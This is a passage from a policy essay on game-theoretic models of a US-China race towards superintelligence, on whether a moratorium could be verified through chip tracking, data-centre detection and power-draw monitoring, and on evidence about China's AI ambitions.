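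The missile example used by Emery-Xu and colleagues shows how a mistaken belief can drive a race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed that they were far behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with 40 in the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that proof of a real Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans from racing. That seems unlikely for a superpower facing nuclear weapons. A state with the resources to catch up may well try harder when it sees clear evidence that it is behind, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite.

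### A model of a moratorium

Both of these models treat disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which is strange if disaster could mean extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but they publish every equation, so anyone can check what the conclusion depends on.

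Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities describe the contest:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and resources. It is 0 at parity and has no upper limit.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a state gains just as much from a rival's safe success as from its own, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
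- The cost of disaster, C, measures how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When σ is close to 0, the more capable state almost always wins.

A pausing state has a safety level of 1, meaning that its AI never causes disaster. A racing state has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster. Writing s for a state's own safety level and r for its rival's, its expected payoff is

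P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

The first bracket applies when the state wins. The state gains 1 if its AI is safe and loses C if it is not. The second bracket applies when the rival wins. The state then gets 1 − W if the rival's AI is safe and loses C if it is not. In each case, only the winner's safety level matters.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the safety level of a racing state. The thresholds follow from setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing and solving for C. With q as the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state should

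- pause in reply to a pause if C is at least [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1
- pause even in reply to a race if C is at least [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Because q differs between the leader and the laggard, the two formulas produce four thresholds. Roussel and colleagues use them to divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In *Safe Harmony*, the only stable outcome is for both states to pause. In *Preemption*, both race. *Trust* is the stag hunt and has two stable outcomes, one in which both states pause and one in which both race. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

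### The thresholds in numbers

Suppose that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). Losing to a safe rival is then worth 0, so a C of 2 means that disaster is twice as far below losing as winning is above it. The formulas give these minimum values of C:

| Capability gap | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
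|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parity) | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.2 | any C | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.4 |
| Unbounded | any C | any C | 4.18 | 18.7 |

Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −C. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, but winning then carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6.

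Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. The state's chance of winning drops from 50 to 18 per cent, while the overall risk of disaster falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win. Disaster has to be about 8.9 times as bad as victory is good before pausing is worthwhile. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the two states are in a trust game. The trust they need falls quickly as C rises, with each having to be about 79 per cent sure that the other will pause at a C of 2 and about 31 per cent sure at a C of 4.

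With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It will answer a pause with a pause at any C, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone, so it will pause only if C is at least 3.56. If C is below 1.35, both states race. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.56, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other very much, since the leader would pause whatever the laggard did and the laggard knows it.

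The trust game does not exist at this gap, because with these settings it requires a gap below about 0.13. Mutual reassurance therefore matters most between states that are nearly level. Once one state is clearly ahead, the problem is giving the laggard a reason to stop. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a pact for such cases, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this sharing reduces W. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's first threshold at a gap of 0.2 from 3.56 to about 2.2.

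As the lead grows without limit, the leader's thresholds both fall to −1. Disaster always has some cost, so the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard's thresholds approach about 4.2 and 18.7, so it still prefers to race if C is below 4.2. But its chance of winning is almost zero, and racing multiplies that chance by at most about 4.5, so it gains very little by racing and even a small cost or penalty would deter it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a model with a related result, in which a laggard that is not very capable leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

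The risk of disaster therefore approaches zero when one state is so far ahead that nobody can catch it. This result seems to favour dominance by one state, but it depends heavily on what Roussel and colleagues mean by a pause.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In this model, a state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe. "Pausing" therefore means careful development that always works, unlike an ordinary moratorium, which stops development. This is why a dominant leader gives up nothing by pausing.

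Suppose instead that a state cannot win if it pauses, and that if both states pause they stay as they are, an outcome worth 0.5, midway between winning and losing. A state that races alone now wins for certain and gets 0.85 − 0.15C. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too once C exceeds about 2.3, whether it leads or lags and whatever the gap. But a state should never pause while its rival races, because it would give up every chance of winning without making anyone safer. *Safe Harmony* and *Subversion* therefore no longer occur, and the game is a race when C is below 2.3 and a stag hunt when C is above it. A state with an unbounded lead would also race if it judged C to be below 2.3, and would run the full 15 per cent risk.

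That risk is a rough estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Median forecasts for extinction alone tend to be around 5 per cent. Respondents were judging how AI might turn out, but the model depends on the extra danger from racing instead of pausing, which nobody has measured.

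Changing the assumed risk of racing moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. At parity, they are 2.9 and 5.2 if racing carries a 5 per cent risk, and 0.6 and 21 if it carries a 30 per cent risk. A more dangerous race therefore makes states readier to answer a pause with a pause, but far less ready to pause alone. This happens because the model uses one number for both the danger a racing state accepts and the speed it gains. In reality, a government might take a large risk for little extra speed, or a small risk for a lot. The general pattern of a trust game between two thresholds is much less sensitive to these changes than any particular number.

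The label on σ is also misleading. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always builds it. Raising σ instead makes the winner depend more on luck and less on corner-cutting, which gives states more reason to hold back. Doubling σ to 0.2, for example, lowers the thresholds at parity to about 0.8 and 2.2. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about decisive races.

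#### States choose more than once

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, though governments can change course every year. Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated version of their game, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and both countries earn some return from ordinary AI in the meantime. The countries agree to hold back, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. When AGI is probably many rounds away, restraint is stable as long as the returns from ordinary AI are higher when both hold back than when both accelerate. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain to punish a defector, and whether restraint holds depends on the prize and the danger, as in the single-round game. An agreement that works for years could therefore break down shortly before AGI arrives, when restraint matters most.

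Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two developers who can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The developers are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced developer gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the developers only race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, as in the stag hunt.

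The two cutoffs for the risk are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the developers' top speed, α is the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5, and they fall to 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a developer that waits for safety research gives up less growth.

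Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises risk, because the two findings concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable each team is before making a single choice, and a team that learns a rival is close may gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the information is about what a rival is doing while there is still time to respond. Without it, a developer that speeds up in secret gains a longer head start. For a moratorium, the most helpful information is whether the other side has slowed down, which raises the problem of detecting cheating.

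*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can each stop only once, and who may each suspect that the other will never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would have preferred to stop. This outcome becomes very unlikely when trust is high. Getting news about the rival faster doesn't always help, because it can tempt each developer to wait for the other to stop first. Two governments that each say they would slow down if the other did can get stuck in the same way.

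#### States contain many players, and they may disagree about C

A government can hold back only if its companies do. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms favour speed more. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An agreement with China would not by itself remove the pressure that American laboratories put on each other. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such domestic contests matter, as do elections that reward short-term decisions.

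They also give both states the same C. Suppose two evenly matched states disagree, and one puts C at 10 while the other puts it at 1. Under the original thresholds, the worried state pauses whatever happens and the other races. The race then carries a 12 per cent risk of disaster, only a little lower than if both had raced. A deeply alarmed government therefore has a strong interest in convincing its rival of the danger, but the rival has some reason to suspect that the warnings are a trick to slow it down.

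Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as a serious harm. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of AI safety institutes. Support from within the industry has grown since then. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing capabilities development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several other American AI companies backed the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. But the relevant values of C are Trump's and Xi's own estimates. Governments can sign declarations and set up institutes without giving up much, and Trump has said he wants to leave AI where it is. Nothing on record shows that either leader puts C high enough that racing would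 no longer be his best response if the other paused.

### The argument that states can only race

Some theorists doubt that a high C would help. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players that decide when to deploy AGI, with nearly all the benefit going to the first. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Tan concludes that a greater danger widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, without slowing the race.

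The same cancellation appears in the RAND model's tables. If the rival accelerates, a country gains 2 by accelerating too, whether the danger subtracts 1 or 3 from its payoff. The larger penalty makes a difference only if the rival holds back. Tan assumes that a race has already begun and that the rival will accelerate by default, while Abraham and colleagues allow for a rival that might hold back. The two results are compatible. Fear of disaster alone will not stop a state that is certain its rival is about to deploy, but it can stop one that has good reason to expect restraint. Tan's remedies include sharing the prize, which reduces the reward for coming first in either model.

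The cancellation also requires that a state's own caution not reduce the danger once its rival is racing. Roussel and colleagues assume that caution does reduce it, because a careful state might still win and its AI would be safe. This assumption produces their higher threshold, above which a state pauses even if its rival races. The assumption fits a world in which the first superintelligence prevents any others. If the loser's dangerous AI can still cause a catastrophe, a state's caution protects it much less. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losing state affect safety too, the race in their model became more dangerous, because each side could leave some of the safety work to the other.

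*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues more generally that AI development is a "structural tragedy", in which racing is the only equilibrium of a single round although everyone would prefer that all show restraint. A computer-checked proof confirms that this result follows from two conditions: racing is better for each player than restraint whatever the others do, and restraint by all is better for everyone than racing by all. Whether AI meets the first condition remains open, and it would not if the potential disaster were bad enough. Dasdan accepts that the security dilemma can take the form of a stag hunt, in which the first condition does not hold, and claims the tragic structure for AI only where the payoffs satisfy both conditions. Dasdan also works out when the threat of a permanent return to racing would sustain cooperation over repeated rounds.

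Dasdan's main example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded their use of drones despite international talks on regulating such weapons. The war shows how quickly competition can overwhelm restraint. But drones pose little danger to the army that builds them, so the shared risk is small and the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. A superintelligence that its makers could not control, however, would threaten them as much as their enemies.

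Dasdan also draws on the familiar result that when N actors share a fixed harm, the temptation to defect grows with N. This describes overfishing and pollution well, but not extinction, because adding more states to the race does not reduce what each would lose. More rivals still make restraint harder, because one state's pause does less to prevent a disaster that any of the others could cause. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore be easier to sustain while they remain the only two countries able to build the most advanced AI.

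## Whether compliance could be checked and violations answered

A state that is willing to hold back as long as its rival does needs a way to verify whether the rival is holding back. Verification also discourages cheating, because a state that cheats might be caught.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that, compared with keeping to a limit on AI development, a government would gain 10 by secretly breaking it if its rivals didn't find out, and lose 30 if they did. If p is the chance of detection, the average gain from cheating is (1 − p) × 10 − p × 30, which is negative when p exceeds 10 / (10 + 30), or 25 per cent. Inspectors could therefore deter this government even if they missed almost three-quarters of violations.

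The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises with the potential gain. If a government would gain G by cheating undetected and lose L if caught, the required chance is G / (G + L). With a loss of 30, that is 75 per cent for a gain of 90 and 90 per cent for a gain of 270. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may therefore be very hard to deter. Deterrence also depends on the government's own estimate of the risk, so one that overrates its ability to keep secrets may cheat even when inspection is good.

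### What inspectors can see

MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, writes in its *Summary* (2026) that verifiers want to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI can do. New chips are the easiest to follow because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these plants could count the chips and follow each one to a registered data centre.

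Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell inspectors where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public records and satellite images, covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

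Large data centres can be detected by their power use and cooling equipment. The table shows how quickly these signs become harder to detect as sites get smaller. It measures size in H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, and also gives the time each site would need to train a model with 10^25 arithmetic operations if every chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about 40 per cent of its peak).

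| Size of site | Power | Visible signs | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for a building of its size | 1 month |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 10 months |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | None; it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a public research project, but nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. Electricity records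 could help find one, but only if the local power company cooperated, and cryptocurrency mines draw the same kind of heavy, steady load.

Inspectors could also gather evidence from people by interviewing staff, tracking where leading researchers work and protecting whistleblowers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could set up these arrangements fairly quickly but shouldn't rely on them alone, since a government can secretly pressure its employees and cannot prove that no other team exists. Small sites also employ fewer people who might talk. Whistleblowers run a much greater risk in an authoritarian state than in a democracy, so the United States would probably learn less this way than China would.

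### What inspectors would miss

Algorithms, the methods that turn data and compute into a working model, leave almost no physical trace. A state could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use the results on large machines that inspectors monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors check training runs on monitored machines for new methods, but accepts that this cannot prevent research and training in secret data centres.

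Copied model weights are just as hard to detect, because the owner of a stolen or secretly copied model still has the original and inspectors would find nothing missing. Harack and colleagues add that small changes to a finished model take relatively little compute, so inspectors could not police them once its weights had spread widely.

Developers may also learn to train large models across many small data centres. Harack and colleagues assume they will, with little loss of efficiency. A project that needed 10,000 chips could then spread them across 100 containers in 100 ordinary places.

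The supply of chips at least limits how much cheating is possible, because a secret project cannot use chips that inspectors have accounted for. That limit is loose at present, since about a million chips are untraced, and a tenth of them could perform 10^26 operations in a month if each matched an H100.

### A scheme for declared data centres

Harack and colleagues propose a way to check what happens inside a data centre that a government has declared. Suppose China wants to show the United States that such a centre has never used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. (In a real agreement, the United States would do the same for China.)

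1. Experts from both countries inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. They also set up a *digital perimeter*, a boundary that data should not be able to cross unnoticed.
2. As the centre works, its hardware produces *cryptographic commitments*, short strings calculated from the data and code in use. The United States receives the strings, which reveal nothing about the data. If China later altered its records, they would no longer match.
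3. China sends its encrypted records to a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country, which both governments inspect and jointly control. Computers there check the records against the strings.
4. The United States supplies tests for the neutral centre to run on the records. It can keep parts of them secret so that China cannot prepare for them.
5. Both governments receive the result, such as whether every training run stayed below the limit, and the neutral centre deletes the records.

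If the result is unclear, a human assessor could read the records, but would then have to live apart from most of society for a time to keep the secrets from getting out.

Some parts of this scheme are already on the market, while others have never been built.

| Part | Current state | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that run agreed code on private data and release only the result | Available in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips; may not withstand attack by a great power | Ready for commercial models |
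| Network devices that produce the commitments | Mature components, but no proven system at this scale | Possibly several months of focused work to make the devices |
| Neutral data centre under joint control | Construction could start, but its security problems have no publicly known solution | Unknown |
| Whole scheme at a few key data centres | Not built | About 1 year with a crash programme |
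| Whole scheme with wider coverage | Not built | 1 to 3 years of intense effort |

*AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration of the first part, in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined showed that organisations could inspect a piece of code together and run it on each other's private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks the technology is good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. The time estimates date from July 2025, and in April 2026 Harack still expected a robust system to take a few years. Nobody has attempted such a project, so these are informed guesses.

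Researchers have started work on the missing pieces. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. This would help with the second step, because neither government is likely to trust a chip the other designed.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a simpler check: measuring the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of use. The detection software learned only from permitted work, which here meant idling and *inference*, the running of a finished model. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in one of five ways. In continuous use it caught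 all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. Two other detectors from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, learned from labelled examples of training instead. Their detection rates fell as low as 48 and 43 per cent against disguises missing from those examples, although a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp brought theirs back to at least 98 per cent.

An operator could defeat Kimpson's method by mixing training into the recordings of permitted work that set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 in those recordings, the software missed every period of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. False alarms could also be a problem. The software raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have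 to look for patterns across many chips instead, which seems feasible because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once.

All these methods apply only to computers that inspectors know about. They make cheating harder at declared sites, so a determined cheat would use hidden ones, and finding those would still depend on satellites, chip records and informers.

### Inspection and secrets

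Each government would have to give its rival access to some of its most valuable buildings. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the difficulty in a 2020 article, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, on which Harack and colleagues draw. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may reveal secrets that an adversary can exploit. An inspector who counts the weapons at a military base, for instance, may also learn how to attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection catches cheating often enough to deter it and reveals little enough for the host to tolerate. Harack and colleagues note that the conflict is milder when an inspection reveals only whether the host is complying, or when the rival's spies already know the secrets.

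In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that no such level of inspection exists for AI, which lies in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. By contrast, they say, an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces, because nuclear technology is confined to a few dedicated facilities. They argue that inspectors checking an advanced AI model would probably need to see secrets such as its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use. They conclude that the harm to security from such openness will always outweigh the benefits of restraint.

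Vaynman and Volpe's objection is the most serious one to verifying AI agreements, and it is convincing for rules about how armies use AI. Even Harack and colleagues expect that after five years of serious effort, governments could verify limits on AI weapons only to a limited degree. The objection is weaker for a cap on the size of training runs, because an inspector needs to know only how much computing took place, not what the model learned. Governments could in principle use a neutral data centre to check more detailed rules without revealing the algorithms to anyone. But no such facility exists, so Vaynman and Volpe are right about detailed rules today, though they may turn out to be wrong in a few years.

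Even counting chips can reveal sensitive information, since a military that depends on them will not want an enemy to know where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting such chips in movable containers, so that inspectors could monitor what a container does without knowing where it is.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members would have to give their military systems digital watermarks or distinctive hardware, and would supply military AI only to countries that did the same. This could reduce the suspicion that civilian models are secretly military. But it would not limit how capable models become, so it would do little to prevent a loss of control.

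### How better training methods erode a limit

Governments would limit compute because they can measure it, but they care about how capable a model is. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a limit that rules out a dangerous model now may allow one later. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that limits will have to be lowered as a result, but they give no yearly rate. The falling price of running models is a poor substitute for one, because it also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

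Improvements in training efficiency would greatly weaken a fixed limit on computation at any plausible rate of progress. Suppose that a dangerous model now takes 10^27 operations to train and that governments set the limit at 10^25, a hundredth of that. If the number of operations required halves every year, a laboratory could train the model legally after 6.6 years. If it falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, that would take 4.2 years, and if it falls to a tenth, 2 years.

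Governments could keep lowering the limit, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already range from 10^27 operations down to 10^24. But a smaller site can exceed a lower limit, and smaller sites are harder to find. A secret site needs about 10,000 H100s to reach 10^25 operations in a month, and satellites have a good chance of spotting it if its owner doesn't try to hide it. Reaching 10^24 in a month takes only 1,000 H100s, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. Faster chips make the problem worse because the same computing power fits into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail, while chip tracking and the monitoring of declared sites should hold up better.

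A cap on training also doesn't cover a newer way to improve a model's results. Harack and colleagues note that "reasoning" models do more of their computing when people use them, so a developer may get better results without another large training run. Restrictions on research could slow the erosion of the cap's effectiveness, but inspectors would have to police algorithms, which are among the hardest things to observe.

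### Penalties and the time to apply them

Researchers have written much more about detecting violations than about responding to them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not go beyond detection, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves proportionate responses to future work.

The United States could penalize a violator by cutting off its supply of chips, but it already withholds many advanced chips from China, so it has less left to cut off. It could relax its export controls as part of an agreement and threaten to restore them. Restored controls would work slowly against a country with a large stock of chips, and the threat would weaken as China made more of its own.

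Economic sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so a government thinking of cheating may doubt that others will impose them. Suppose the government in the opening example expects that, if it is caught, its rivals will impose the penalty of 30 only half the time, and that otherwise it will neither gain nor lose. Its average loss from being caught is then 15, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

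The injured state could also resume its own development. The threat to do so is credible, because a state that has just learned of a rival's secret project will want to resume anyway. It deters only if the injured state can still catch up, and carrying it out restarts the race the agreement was meant to stop. Some strategists support sabotaging the violator's data centres, which could start a war.

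Harack and colleagues describe penalties that take effect without a new political decision. Each state could place part of its compute in neutral data centres abroad, and would lose access to it if it left the agreement. The two sides could increase these deposits together as trust grew. Chips could also be made to need a regular licence to keep working, which a rival or a joint body could stop issuing to a state that broke the agreement. Few governments would want a rival to be able to shut down part of their economy, but they might accept it if each side had the same power over the other.

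All of these penalties depend on governments responding in time. Nuclear inspectors consider *breakout time*, the time a state would need to build a bomb, when they decide how often to inspect. A secret site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a month, so an annual inspection might find only a finished model that its owners could already have copied. One remedy for declared sites, described by Harack and colleagues, is to lock the hardware until inspectors have approved the training plan. If the site were hidden, other governments would have to find it, agree on what they had found and act before the run ended.

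Detecting a violation too late weakens deterrence as much as not detecting it. If inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of discovering a violation but half of their discoveries come too late to stop the violator from benefiting, the chance of discovering it in time is 20 per cent, which is low enough to make cheating worthwhile in the opening example.

### Whether imperfect checks are enough

These problems give a government good reason to hesitate. It would open its data centres to a rival, might still miss a secret site with 1,000 chips, and could lose everything if that site produced a superintelligence.

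But a secret project has to stay secret for a long time, and each check is another chance to expose it. Three independent checks that each have a 10 per cent chance of finding the project have a 27 per cent chance together, just above the 25 per cent in the opening example. This calculation holds only if the checks are independent. A site small enough to escape a satellite will probably also escape a search of electricity records, whereas a defector could reveal a site of any size.

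Imperfect checks can also give an honest government enough confidence to keep complying. In the moratorium model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, when disaster was twice as bad as victory was good, each of two evenly matched states had to be about 79 per cent sure that the other would pause before pausing itself. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that its rival is complying, and its inspectors catch half of all violations and raise no false alarms. If they find nothing, it should become 82 per cent sure, which is enough for it to keep pausing. A government that started at 50 per cent would reach only 67 per cent and should still race. Inspections this good can therefore save an agreement only if the states already trust each other a fair amount.

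States have accepted very different standards of proof in past weapons treaties. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. After joining, the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme. For chemical weapons, governments spent decades working out how to verify a ban before they agreed to one. A government that believes superintelligence could decide the balance of power will want a standard at least as strict as the one for chemical weapons, so work on verification would have to start years before the treaty.

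## Trust, domestic politics and the record of nuclear arms control

Inspectors can tell a government what its rival is doing now, but not what the rival plans to do later. Even after checking everything it can, the government still has to judge the rival's aims, decide whether the deal favours the other side, and win over its own companies and legislators.

### Whether China is racing

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies are racing to AGI but China is not. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have also traced how the story that China is racing spread, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on their work. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it.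 One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that new restrictions would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

Some people who tell this story believe it, as Transformer accepts, and a company that profits from a warning can still be right. China's own policies and spending are better evidence than the motives of the people giving the warning. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and aims to spread AI through industry. The government has not pooled the country's compute, which a state-led push for AGI would require. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese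 policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and compared spending by Chinese and American companies. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each.

Evidence on the other side comes mostly from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, set out a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, which suggests that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence*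 (jacquesthibs, 2026).

Talk of AGI can be marketing, as with the "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that Qian mentions in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*. But developers may also pursue self-improving AI without describing it that way. In February 2026 the developer MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code, and a state-backed institute in Shanghai has described a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that both seem to be attempting it. Qian calls the government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and notes that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 directs officials to "explore pathways" to AGI and lists this separately from work on large general-purpose models.

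Most likely, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but their government has not organised a national effort to get there first. The reason is less clear. Low spending could reflect a choice or a shortage of chips. Chinese engineers cited in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* said that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and that training the best models still depended largely on foreign hardware, which they reach through partners abroad. China does have what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" for making chips. If that programme succeeds, China will be able to race later even if it isn't racing now.

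A change of course would probably be visible in steps such as a state takeover of large data centres or an order to stop publishing model weights. Chinese laboratory leaders told Asia Society in July that they had felt no official pressure to close their models, although the press reported that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the best ones.

Chinese officials have also begun to talk about catastrophe, though not always the kind that worries Americans. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). That same week China dismissed American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Two months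 later *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs points out. Still, it is better evidence that people near the top of the Party take the danger seriously than a summit declaration would be.

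An American official could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh says about China and still be reluctant to pause, because a follower loses less from a pause than the leader does and may use the time to catch up. Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted by Thompson, says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security.

### How a false belief can come true

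Suppose that China would hold back if it trusted the United States to do the same, as in the trust game, and that Washington wrongly believes China is racing. Washington speeds up and cuts off China's supply of chips. Chinese leaders don't know that a mistaken belief led to these steps, so they conclude that the United States is racing and trying to cripple them, and that holding back alone would be foolish. When they speed up in turn, American officials take it as confirmation that China was racing all along, and nobody has reason to notice that the original belief was wrong.

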